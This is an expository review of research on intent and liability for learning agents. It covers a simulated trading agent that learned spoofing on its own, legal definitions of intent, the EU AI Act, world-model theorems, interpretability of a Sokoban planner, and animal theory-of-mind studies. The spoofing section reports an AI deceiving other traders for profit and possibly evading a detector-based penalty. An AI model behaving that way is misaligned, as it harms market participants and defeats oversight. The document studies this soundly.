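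Proving that the program was careless would not help either, because under the regulator's guidance reckless trading is not spoofing. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) suggests that a program that learned to spoof without anyone planning it might therefore break no rule. For people, spoofing is a serious offence. The regulator resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one with a record $920 million settlement.

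Recklessness is one of several degrees of fault that lawyers distinguish. Bob, who burned down his garage for the insurance money, can illustrate them.

| Degree of fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct intent | Bob burns down his garage in order to collect the insurance |
| Oblique intent | He has no wish to destroy Alice's car, but knows that the fire almost certainly will |
| Recklessness | He knows that the fire could well spread to a neighbour's shed, and starts it anyway |
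| Negligence | It never occurs to him that the fire could spread, but it would have occurred to a reasonable person |

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, describes how English and American law treat intent. People can directly intend something they don't want. An English court, for example, found that a man who bribed a mayor had intended to corrupt him, even though the man's aim was to expose corruption. People can also intend something unlikely, as a gunman does when he tries to hit a target from so far away that he will probably miss.

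All the degrees in the table except negligence depend on what the person actually foresaw. Recklessness also has an objective part, because a court decides whether the risk was reasonable to take. That is harder to judge for a program that acts very often. If each trade has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing some harm, the chance of causing it at least once in 1,000 trades is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

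### Requirements for an algorithm that intends

Ashton wanted a legal definition of intent that would work for any kind of algorithm. He listed ten things that must be in place before it makes sense to ask whether an algorithm intended something. The agent needs a world that it can partly observe and can change by choosing actions. There must be workable concepts of probability, causation and results, and it must be possible to model how actions change the world. The agent needs its own causal model to predict results, and a court needs an accurate one to compare it with. The agent also needs aims and plans, which can depend on circumstances.

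An agent that meets these requirements directly intends a result if four conditions hold when it acts:

1. It could have done something else.
2. It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. By its own estimate, its action can cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause it.

Ashton drew up twelve further criteria for a good definition of intent. For instance, whether an agent intended something should not depend on whether it succeeded. An agent that intends a result should also count as intending the steps necessary to reach it.

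A test for intent needs more care with side effects. Suppose someone plants a bomb on a plane to claim the plane's insurance, and the bomb has a 30% chance of going off. If oblique intent required the passengers' deaths to be almost certain when the bomb is planted, the bomber would not obliquely intend them. Ashton instead asks how likely the deaths are if the plan works. They are then almost certain, so the bomber obliquely intends them.

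The second half of the fourth condition is too broad. It implies that Bob directly intended to destroy Alice's car, because he could have left his matches alone and knew that doing so was less likely to destroy it. A separate category of oblique intent would then be unnecessary. Ashton defends the clause by pointing out that courts infer an aim from conduct, as when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head.

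Model-free learners have trouble meeting the third condition. Ashton thought they might have implicit plans, because their expected rewards carry information about later states, but he recognised that they may not predict the results of their actions at all. He also thought investigators would benefit greatly from being able to inspect an algorithm, since they can't inspect a defendant's mind. In a Q-learner, though, they would find only estimates of reward.

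### A trader that learns to cancel its orders

Byrd created such a case in a simulated stock market with 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones, which tried to predict price moves from the list of unfilled orders. He added a Q-learner whose reward was its profit on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange. It could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the current price, replace or cancel its unfilled orders, sell, or do nothing.

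A spoofer can make money in this market by buying shares and then placing large buy orders that it does not want anyone to fill. The fast traders mistake these orders for real demand and push the price up, and the spoofer then sells its shares and cancels the orders. The Q-learner learned to do this without being told to. After ten simulated days of training, it averaged between $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its waiting orders, compared with about $405 for a version that could only buy, sell or do nothing.

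Byrd had also trained a neural network to recognise spoofing from sequences of 20 actions, using examples from a spoofer he wrote by hand. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unrestricted learner scored 0.755 on average and the restricted one scored 0.000. Another hand-written spoofer scored 0.842.

Under Ashton's definition, the learner meets the first condition because it could have done nothing. It meets the second for cancelling its orders, since it can observe whether it has orders waiting, but not for misleading other traders, since it can't observe what they believe. It fails the third for both results because its table contains the expected profit from placing an order, with no estimate of whether it will later cancel the order or whether anyone will be misled.

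A prosecutor might still have a chance, because the statute mentions only an intent to cancel. If the firm froze the policy before using it, the policy already determined what the program would do in each state. Ashton suggests that such a commitment could be easier to prove in an algorithm than in a person. If the policy cancelled its large orders in almost every situation that could follow, one could reasonably say that the cancellation was already settled when it placed them. The argument would be weaker if the policy cancelled them only when the market moved, as honest traders do.

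Ayres and Balkin's approach starts with the firm. The fast traders lost a lot of money, though the ordinary traders did slightly better than before, probably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them. A court would then ask whether the firm could reasonably have prevented the losses. Byrd showed one way to prevent them, by multiplying the reward for a profitable trade by 1 minus the detector's score. At a score of 0.755, a profit of $1,000 would count as only $245. Agents trained this way scored 0.072 and still made about $20,000 a day.

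This profit is suspiciously high, at roughly 50 times what the restricted learner made. The fast traders also lost nearly 50 times as much as they did with the restricted learner. Some of the extra profit may have come from manipulation that the detector did not recognise, and Byrd accepts that his method can prevent only what the detector recognises. A firm could take this precaution, satisfy a court that it had been careful, and still run a manipulative program.

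### Whether a firm could have known

Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so a developer may claim that nobody could have predicted what the program would learn. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that developers should not escape liability just because the harm came about in a new or obscure way. It is already difficult to claim that market manipulation was unforeseeable, because researchers have been simulating it for more than a decade.

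*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to model when spoofing pays. Its agents chose from a set of actions that already included manipulative ones. Later agents had to find the manipulation themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which an agent rewarded for profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. It also describes a 2020 study in which spoofing could be adapted to evade improved detectors, but the adaptation made it less effective.

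Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an actor-critic agent that had to start and finish with no shares. In their simulated market, a large order moved the price only slightly more than a small one. Buying 20 shares one at a time raised the price 20 times as much as buying a single share, but selling all 20 at once lowered it by only about 1.35 times the single-share amount. An agent could therefore profit by buying gradually and then selling everything at once, if its trades were small enough to keep trading costs down. After 500 practice runs, the agent bought for 20 steps and sold at the last one, without access to the formula that set the price.

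There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The reward formula itself favoured buying at each step, and when Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed its sign, the agent sold first instead. The strategy also made a reliable profit only when prices were fairly calm. At the volatility the researchers estimated from Microsoft's shares, neither the agent nor a program that knew the true formula made a statistically significant profit.

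*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) concludes from studies of spoofing that the practice often arises among trading agents. It did in simulations that researchers designed so that manipulation could be profitable, but these provide little evidence of how often spoofing happens on real exchanges. They do show that a firm should test for spoofing if it rewards a program only for profit and lets it place and cancel orders.

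### Whose intent counts

Some courts have looked for intent in the programmer. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Ashton discusses, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether the other side had known the price was a mistake. Because the other side's program always gave the same output for the same input, the court considered what its programmer had known and intended when writing it. This approach is less helpful for Byrd's learner, whose programmer specified the reward and the possible actions but not the strategy.

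An offence that requires intent would still apply to a firm that noticed the spoofing and kept the program running, since the firm would then have an intent of its own. Ashton adds that courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid finding something out as if they had known it. The difficult case is an honest firm that did not look hard enough. Negligence fits that case well, but the firm's conduct would not count as spoofing unless legislators changed the offence.

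Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose a middle course in which courts would weigh a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular law, without treating the system as a person. This could fill the gap in the law on spoofing. But a finding of intent would then be partly a decision about what each law needs, so the same act could count as intentional under one law but not another.

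### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which bans some manipulative uses of AI, already takes effects into account. The draft that Ashton and Franklin discuss covered systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" distort someone's behaviour. The final text adds deceptive and "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and it applies if either the aim or the effect of the techniques is to distort people's behaviour significantly. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as quoted in AI Law Decoded's *Prohibited AI Practices Under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even if neither the provider nor the user intended the distortion.

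Besides affecting behaviour, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, such harm can be financial.

Holla's *The AI Act explained*, a law firm's summary, reports that the ban, despite the word "purposefully", also covers manipulative techniques that a system picked up unintentionally from examples in its training data. The same reasoning should apply to techniques learned from reward without any examples, though that is an inference from the summary.

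It is doubtful whether the ban would cover Byrd's trader, because its victims were other programs and Article 5 protects the decisions of persons. The rule is also largely untested. A year after the bans took effect in February 2025, regulators had announced no action to enforce them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### What people call a lie

Juries often have to decide what someone intended without a definition, so it matters how ordinary people use the word. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested this with 333 people in the United States, who each read one version of a short story. A hotel receptionist named Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want anyone to disturb her. When a guest asks to speak to her, Ken says she is not in the hotel. Depending on the version, Ken was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot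 that could make its own decisions. In half the versions his statement was false, and in the other half it was accidentally true because the manager had just gone out.

When the statement was false, 92% said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People were also about equally likely to say that the human and the robot intended to deceive the guest when the statement was false. When it was true, Kneer's statistical model implies that about 97% thought the human intended to deceive and 78% thought the robot did. People blamed the robot as much as the human in both cases.

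These answers are weaker evidence about learned behaviour than they seem, because in the story the robot "thinks" the manager is in her office, so nobody had to decide whether a robot can have beliefs. To address the dispute about the feint, an experimenter would have to describe an agent that says whatever has earned it reward and let readers judge what it believes. The answers may also depend on the topic. Kneer mentions a study in which people accepted that a robot's painting was art but would not say that the robot had intended to make a painting.

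Ordinary usage can show how jurors are likely to understand "lie" and "intend", and how they may assign blame, but not whether a particular program represents what anyone believes. People also say that a plant wants light, which doesn't show that plants have desires. Kneer accepts that robots may lack intentions on stricter philosophical accounts, but thinks that ordinary attitudes determine how people treat them. He also warns that people who blame a robot may put too little blame on the humans who use it, and reports that he and a colleague found this in other experiments. For Ayres and Balkin, this risk would be a good reason to keep a jury's attention on the company.

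## What maximising reward requires an agent to know about its environment

The simulated trader that learned to spoof failed one proposed legal test of intent because its table stored expected profits but no predictions of what its orders would cause. On the representational view, the feinting agent lacks intent for a similar reason. Both arguments assume that a learner can do well without knowing how its environment works. Since 2025, researchers have proved several theorems about when this is possible, which depends mostly on how many different tasks the learner has to do well.

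The theorems concern *world models*, meaning information from which someone could predict the consequences of actions. Some researchers use the phrase for something weaker, an internal map of the environment's current state that doesn't show what actions would do. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) mentions reports of such maps in model-free agents that learned to navigate.

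### What one optimal policy reveals

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) asked how much an observer who knows nothing about an environment would learn about it by finding out which policy earns the most reward there.

Suppose an agent has a single decision to make, whether to leave a room by the left door or the right door, and each door opens with some unknown probability. Every possible environment is a point in a square, with the left door's probability along one side and the right door's along the other. The diagonal where the two probabilities are equal separates the environments where the left door is better from those where the right door is better. If every point was equally likely at the start, learning that the best policy is to go right rules out half of the square. Information that halves the possibilities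 is one *bit*.

In a larger environment, a deterministic policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are m^n such policies. Harwood and colleagues proved that the space of possible environments splits into m^n regions of equal volume, with a different policy best in each. Finding out which policy is best therefore gives the observer

log₂(m^n) = n × log₂ m bits

The proof that the regions for any two policies are equally large starts with an environment where policy A is best. Wherever A and B choose different actions, the proof swaps the effects of those two actions. Policy B now produces the results that A produced before, so B is best in the new environment. This swap pairs every environment in A's region with one in B's region and preserves volume. Ties do not affect the result, because the environments where two policies are equally good take up no volume. The proof works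 for any reward that depends on the state and varies between states. It covers discounted totals, long-run averages and, with a minor condition, totals over a fixed number of steps.

With 20 states and 5 actions, the formula gives 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. A full description of such an environment needs 1,900 independent numbers. It must give the probabilities of 20 possible next states for each of the 100 state-action pairs, and only 19 of those probabilities are free to vary because all 20 must add up to 1. The policy therefore provides about one bit for every 41 numbers in the description.

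A list of 20 choices from 5 options takes 46 bits to write down, so the policy can hold at most 46 bits. By the theorem, all 46 are about the environment, but they specify only which action is best in each state. In the guarded room, where a feint is worth 0.9, feinting is the best policy as long as a straight dash works less than 90% of the time. An observer who knows only that the agent feints cannot tell whether a dash works 50% or 80% of the time.

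The observer also has to know which states earn reward and that the policy is optimal. Similarly, a locksmith can work out the positions of a lock's pins from its key, but the key doesn't predict anything. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form an internal model would take. Their theorem covers only optimal policies that use no memory or random choices, in environments that the agent can observe completely, so it doesn't establish how much information about the environment a good but suboptimal policy contains.

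A table of action values can reveal more than the policy does. Anyone who knows that escape earns 1 can read the dash's value of 0.5 as its chance of success, and the values of 1 and 0 for the two doors after the step left as the chances of escaping through them. The four numbers describe the guarded room almost completely, although the agent uses them only to pick the largest.

In larger environments, one Q-value usually combines the probabilities of many next states, so an observer can't separate them. Q-values for many goals help because each goal adds an equation with the same unknown probabilities. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which an observer can recover an environment's workings from the Q-values of a model-free agent that has learned to pursue many goals. The method does not cover agents that learn no Q-values, and its inventors have not tested it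 in very large environments.

### What many goals require

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent can behave intelligently without an internal model, because the world is its own best model. The good regulator theorem of 1970 was an attempt to prove the opposite, that anything that controls a system well must in some sense be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem shows only that a good controller follows a fixed rule, which could be to do the same thing in every state.

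Their own theorem is about *goal-conditioned* agents, which receive a goal along with their observations and act differently for different goals. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes several steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot is good at this task, its choice shows which option is more likely to succeed. The proof uses many such choices to estimate probabilities.

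Suppose we want to work out how often a dash succeeds in the guarded room from the agent's choices alone. We tell the agent it will make ten dashes, and that we will put it back in the middle after each one. Before it starts, it has to bet on whether at most k dashes will succeed or more than k will. We then repeat the bet with different values of k.

| k | Chance that at most k dashes succeed | Chance that more than k succeed | Better bet |
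|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 83% | More than 3 |
| 4 | 38% | 62% | More than 4 |
| 5 | 62% | 38% | At most 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 17% | At most 6 |

An agent that always picks the better bet switches sides when k reaches 5. Dividing 5 by the ten attempts gives the right probability, 0.5. If a dash worked 80% of the time, the agent would switch at 8. An agent that has learned only to feint has no basis for these choices.

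In the formal version, the goal has the form "do this first and then succeed at most k times, or do that first and then succeed more than k times", and the agent's first action is its bet. An observer who sets such goals for every combination of state, action and next state can recover all the transition probabilities without looking inside the agent.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow for a *failure rate*, δ. For every goal up to a certain *depth*, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Depth is the number of subgoals that the agent has to achieve in order. The bet on ten dashes has a depth of 21, because each dash involves getting into position and then producing a particular result, and the opening choice adds one more. An agent with a low failure rate can bet wrongly only when the two bets are about equally good,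 so it must switch sides close to the right place. The error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability and n is now the depth of the goals, not the number of states.

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.04, the maximum error is about 0.72 at depth 2, 0.24 at depth 10 and 0.10 at depth 50. The depth 2 bound is useless, since guessing 0.5 for every probability is never off by more than 0.5. Greater depth can also compensate for a low success rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still know the probability to within 0.10 if it maintains that success rate at a depth of about 500.

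Rare events are an exception. If something happens 1% of the time, the maximum error at depth 50 is about 0.02, twice the event's probability. An agent could therefore be very capable without having learned that the event ever happens.

Agents that are good only at immediate goals need no world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent chooses optimally for every goal it must reach with its next action, its policy puts no limits on any single transition probability. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good whatever those effects are, so we can't infer the effects from the agent's choices.

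This and Harwood and colleagues' result can both be true, even though theirs also applies to agents that look only one step ahead, provided they can start in any state. Learning that the right door is better rules out half of the square of environments, but the right door's own probability could still be almost anything between 0 and 1.

### How much the theorem proves

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. An optimal policy for an environment of this size holds 46 bits. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, then queried them. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's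 assumptions rule out.

The most experienced agents had tried each pair of state and action about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from that many tries would by itself leave an error of roughly 0.03, so most of the remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned, not from how they were questioned.

But the agents in this experiment were model-based. Each built a model from its wandering and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that questioning can recover an existing model, but it provides no evidence that model-free learners acquire one.

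Harwood and colleagues object that the theorem's goals are unnatural, and that being good at them amounts to modelling the transition probabilities. Both objections seem fair. Hardly anyone asks a robot to succeed in at most five attempts out of ten, and it is not very surprising that an agent must know a probability to bet on it. The theorem is more informative about agents that can follow almost any long instruction, since those instructions include ones like these.

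Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model, for instance to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows. A model that the agent never used would not count as a representation in the sense that matters for intent. In principle, an agent could look up its moves in an enormous table that stores the right first move for every goal separately, without ever predicting anything.

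Dennett's reply to Block's conversation machine also applies to such a table, because the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that nobody could build the table. A compact agent that handles all of these goals must calculate its choices from something smaller than the table, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. A very general agent therefore probably uses its world model, but this conclusion rests on the argument about size, not on the theorem.

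### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that flips a coin between two opposite bets succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices reveal nothing about them. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. Below that limit, the choices of an agent that randomises still reveal the transition probabilities, though less precisely. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.04 and a depth of 51, the maximum error in the estimate rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

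Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough when the agent does not randomise. The observer can ask it to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If an action works 30% of the time, a single success is less likely than three failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.343, but more likely than four, which have a probability of 0.240. The observer can narrow down the action's probability of success from the point at which the agent switches its choice. With this method, the error also shrinks faster as the goals get deeper. This partly answers the complaint about unnatural goals, although a robot's owner is unlikely to set goals like these either.

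The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which would seem to make learning about the environment impossible. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and set no deadline, so the agent can fulfil them by moving at random until the relevant situation has come up often enough. It needs knowledge only for its opening bet, and may even achieve a goal without noticing. The result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, because an agent can then be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for slowness might also make it fail.

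Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks instead what an agent that sees only part of its environment has to remember, and requires it to do well only on average. Suppose a lamp flashes green or red at the start of each episode and then goes out. The right-hand door opens 90% of the time after a green flash and 10% of the time after a red one. When the agent has to bet on whether the door will open, the room looks the same in both cases. If the colours are equally common, an agent whose memory does not distinguish them bets correctly half the time on average, while one that remembers the colour can do so 90% of the time. The first agent loses four-ninths of the success it could have had. An agent that loses much less than this must have an internal state that depends on the colour.

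If no task depended on the lamp, the agent would not need to remember it. Nayebi concludes more generally that, to do well, an agent needs only the knowledge that its tasks test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) contains a related theorem that competence across a fixed set of tasks implies only a partial world model.

Nayebi also shows that simple bets can leave probabilities undetermined when states are hidden. If an agent bets that the right door will open, an observer learns only that the door is more likely than not to open. To find the probability, the observer has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the door and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance until the agent switches.

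An agent can know the transition probabilities perfectly and still not know what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently. Suppose a dash to the left door and a dash to the right door each work half the time. The guard might pick a door at random and block it, in which case an agent blocked on the left would have got out on the right. Or the guard might be alert half the time and able to block either door when alert, in which case the agent would have failed on the right too. The probabilities are the same in both cases. Nayebi proves that in general they do not determine what would have happened, so an agent could pass all of the tests without being able to tell whether its choice of door made the difference.

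### A planner inside a model-free network

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it uses a world model. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* for a model-free agent that plays Crafter, a game with a new map in every episode. They argue from their visualisations that the agent's value function comes to contain an implicit world model, since it could not estimate future reward well without one. The evidence would be stronger if someone changed the supposed model and the agent's behaviour changed to match.

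Researchers have done this for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used a model-free method to train a network on puzzles with four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid. The network has a memory and three layers, and it repeats its calculation three times before each move.

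Bush and colleagues first used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square and from where. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board. This comparison matters because a probe might otherwise have computed the solution from the board's layout instead of reading it from the agent's internal activity.

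Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. Sometimes an obvious route was blocked, and a longer one replaced it before the agent had moved the box. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves before starting, the arrows predicted its later behaviour more accurately, as one would expect if the network was using the extra time to improve a plan.

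To test whether the arrows affected the agent's moves or were only a by-product, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by either. It normally took the short route. They then altered the network's activity so that the squares on the short route carried the signal for "never", and the first square on the long route carried the signal for going that way. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

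| Layer altered | Walking route, learned signals | Walking route, random changes | Box route, learned signals | Box route, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The learned signals worked much better than the random changes in every layer, except for boxes in the first layer, where the difference was modest. The random changes also gave very uneven results. The signals appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to solve more puzzles when it had time to wait. This timing also suggests that the agent uses the signals to plan.

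Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed a network of the same type and found how it builds its routes. The network keeps grids of numbers, called channels, that match the squares of the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will go in a particular direction. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 of these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles the agent solved fell by 57.6 percentage points. Doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 points, while doing it to 37 channels picked at random from the 59 lowered it by 41.3 points.

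The connections between the channels extend a route one square at a time in the direction of the push. They therefore encode where a box ends up after each move, which is part of a world model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase it, so that another can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the earlier probes had partly relied on activity that only happened to coincide with the plan. Directly changing the channels controlled the agent's next move more reliably than using probes did.

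This is much closer to what the representational view requires than anything in the feinting table. Some of the network's internal states carry information about where boxes will go, and these states partly cause its moves. Bush and colleagues also give examples in which walls appear or disappear during a puzzle and the network adapts its plan, so its behaviour depends on whether an action will lead to the outcome.

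It is less clear that the network values the outcome in the way the view requires. A frozen network can change its route, but it would get no signal if solving puzzles stopped earning reward, so it would presumably keep planning routes to the targets. Adams and Dickinson's rats, by contrast, pressed the lever less for food they had learned to dislike.

The agent's goal is also not quite what the reward would suggest. Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of a route's length in the channels, though an observer might say that the agent is trying to finish quickly because each step reduced its reward by 0.1 in training. The agent usually takes short routes because they join up first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They describe the network as a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

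### One task or many

The Sokoban agent in effect faced many tasks, although its single reward function might suggest that the information theorem is the relevant one. A puzzle with 30 open squares allows about 700,000 placements of the player and four boxes, and the agent had to solve puzzles it had never seen, so it could not have memorised a move for each position. Sokoban also falls outside Richens and colleagues' theorem, which requires that the agent can always return to any earlier state. The theorems set a minimum for what an agent must know, and an agent may learn more if that is the easiest way to cope with variety. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

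A narrow learner therefore differs from a general one mainly in the range of situations and goals it has to handle, and less in whether its training method is model-free. A learner that repeatedly faces the same few choices needs to know only which action is best in each. Its success gives us no reason to think it can predict what its actions cause, and a company that runs such a program could fairly say so in its defence. That defence would be much weaker if the system reliably carried out long and varied instructions, because the system could hardly choose so well without information about what its actions lead to. That information need not include what anyone else believes, unless the tasks test for it.

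## Whether reinforcement learners represent other agents

A task tests an agent's knowledge of other minds only if an agent without that knowledge does worse at it. Such tasks are hard to design because an agent that has only learned how others behave can act the same way as one that represents their beliefs. For example, an agent trying to get past a guard might feint left because it has learned that guards run to the side it steps towards, or because it expects the guard to believe that it is going left. Psychologists who study animals have argued for almost fifty years about how to tell these two explanations apart, and most of their arguments apply to programs too.

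### Reading behaviour and reading minds

The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), three philosophers, including Dennett, replied that a good test would require an animal to predict what someone with a false belief will do. If two animals competing for food both know where it is, one can use its own knowledge to predict what the other will do, without attributing any knowledge to its rival.

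Many later experiments tested something simpler, whether animals know what others can see. In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues released a low-ranking and a dominant chimpanzee into an enclosure from opposite sides. Some food was in the open and some was hidden from the dominant animal behind a barrier. The low-ranking chimpanzee, which had a small head start, went for the hidden food more often. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know what others see.

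Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess…*, rejected conclusions of this kind. The chimpanzee could have followed a rule such as "leave food that lies in a straight line from a dominant animal's face". They accepted that following this rule takes some skill, but it requires only information about faces, food and barriers. This objection is known as the *logical problem*. An animal can find out what another sees only from visible cues, so it might always be responding to the cues themselves.

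One proposed solution is to look for an *intervening variable*, a single internal state that connects many cues to many responses. Suppose a bird recognises five signs that it is being watched and has four ways of protecting its food. Learning every combination separately would require 5 × 4 = 20 links, but with one internal state for "being watched" the bird needs only 5 + 4 = 9. A sixth sign would then need one new link instead of four, so once the bird learns it, all four kinds of protection should appear at once. An animal that responds appropriately to a new sign in several ways is therefore more likely to have such a state, though the state could still represent something cruder than being seen, such as danger.

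### Birds that move their stores

Western scrub jays bury food for later. If another bird was watching, they often come back when they are alone and move the food somewhere else. It looks as if they remember who saw them and want to prevent a theft.

*Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* (van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) reproduced this behaviour in simulated birds that could not represent what others saw or knew. Each bird imperfectly remembered where it had stored and recovered food, and followed one rule, supposedly learned earlier in life, to store food far from other birds. It also stored and moved more food when stressed. An onlooker, particularly a dominant one, caused stress, and so did failing to find food.

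A watched bird was stressed, so it began moving its food while the onlooker was still there. It then remembered many hiding places, some of which were now empty. Hours later, when it was alone and no longer remembered whether anyone had watched, it looked in the empty places, became stressed again and moved more food.

Van der Vaart and colleagues compared the simulated birds with real jays from two earlier experiments. Like the jays, the simulated birds moved more food after being watched than after storing it alone, and more when the onlooker was dominant than when it was subordinate. They also moved a larger share of the food in the tray nearest the onlooker. They had avoided that tray, so it held less food and their searches there failed more often.

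The researchers tuned three settings to match the real birds, though the results depended only mildly on the exact values. In the simulation, one rule, together with stress and forgetting, produced three patterns. This counters a common complaint about Penn and Povinelli's approach, that it needs a new rule for every new finding.

The simulation predicted that any stress should make jays store more food. Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested this with eight jays. They let each bird hide peanuts, about 14 on average, secretly removed them all, and then gave the bird 40 more. The jays put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the robbed tray, which shows that they noticed the loss. But they stored no more in total than when they searched a tray that had never held any food.

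In another experiment, each jay hid peanuts in the same tray in two sessions, once while watched and once in private. It later moved more of the peanuts it had hidden while watched than of those it had hidden in private, although both were equally close. Stress from failed searches would not explain why the birds picked out those peanuts.

The stress theory is therefore probably wrong about real jays. But Van der Vaart and colleagues claimed only that the two earlier experiments could be explained without theory of mind, and that still holds. Even the jays tested in the reply might have been following a rule like "move whatever I hid while another bird was there".

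### A guard that cannot see

Cecilia Heyes proposed a stricter test in 1998. A chimpanzee would wear two pairs of goggles, one clear and one opaque, that looked the same from the outside except for the colour of their frames. It would then meet someone wearing one of the pairs. Nothing in that person's behaviour would show whether they could see, so the chimpanzee could tell only from its own experience of wearing the goggles.

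Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, taught ravens to look through a peephole into the next room, where a person was hiding food. Later, nine ravens hid food while a loudspeaker in the next room played raven sounds. When the peephole was open, the birds finished hiding food sooner and returned to improve their hiding places less often than when it was closed. They had done the same when a visible raven was watching. In the peephole test no rival was in sight, so the birds could not have been following anyone's gaze.

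The ravens hid an average of 1.78 items in the part of the room visible through the peephole and 2.78 out of view, a difference that could be due to chance. Some sceptics still think such designs leave another explanation open. The philosopher Kristin Andrews argued in 2005 that an animal in the goggles test might learn only that opaque goggles stop their wearer from doing things.

Similar studies have had mixed results. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result. Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, reached a negative conclusion about whether the jays take account of what another bird wants and can see. One of the researchers, Nicola Clayton, had helped to refute the stress theory.

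The goggles test would also work in the guarded room. Suppose the agent has only faced guards in blue goggles, which are clear. In a separate task, it has worn both blue and red goggles and could see nothing through the red ones. It now meets a guard in red goggles, who hears it move but cannot tell which way, and so blocks a door at random. The agent can see the colour of the goggles, but its state still does not include the guard's position.

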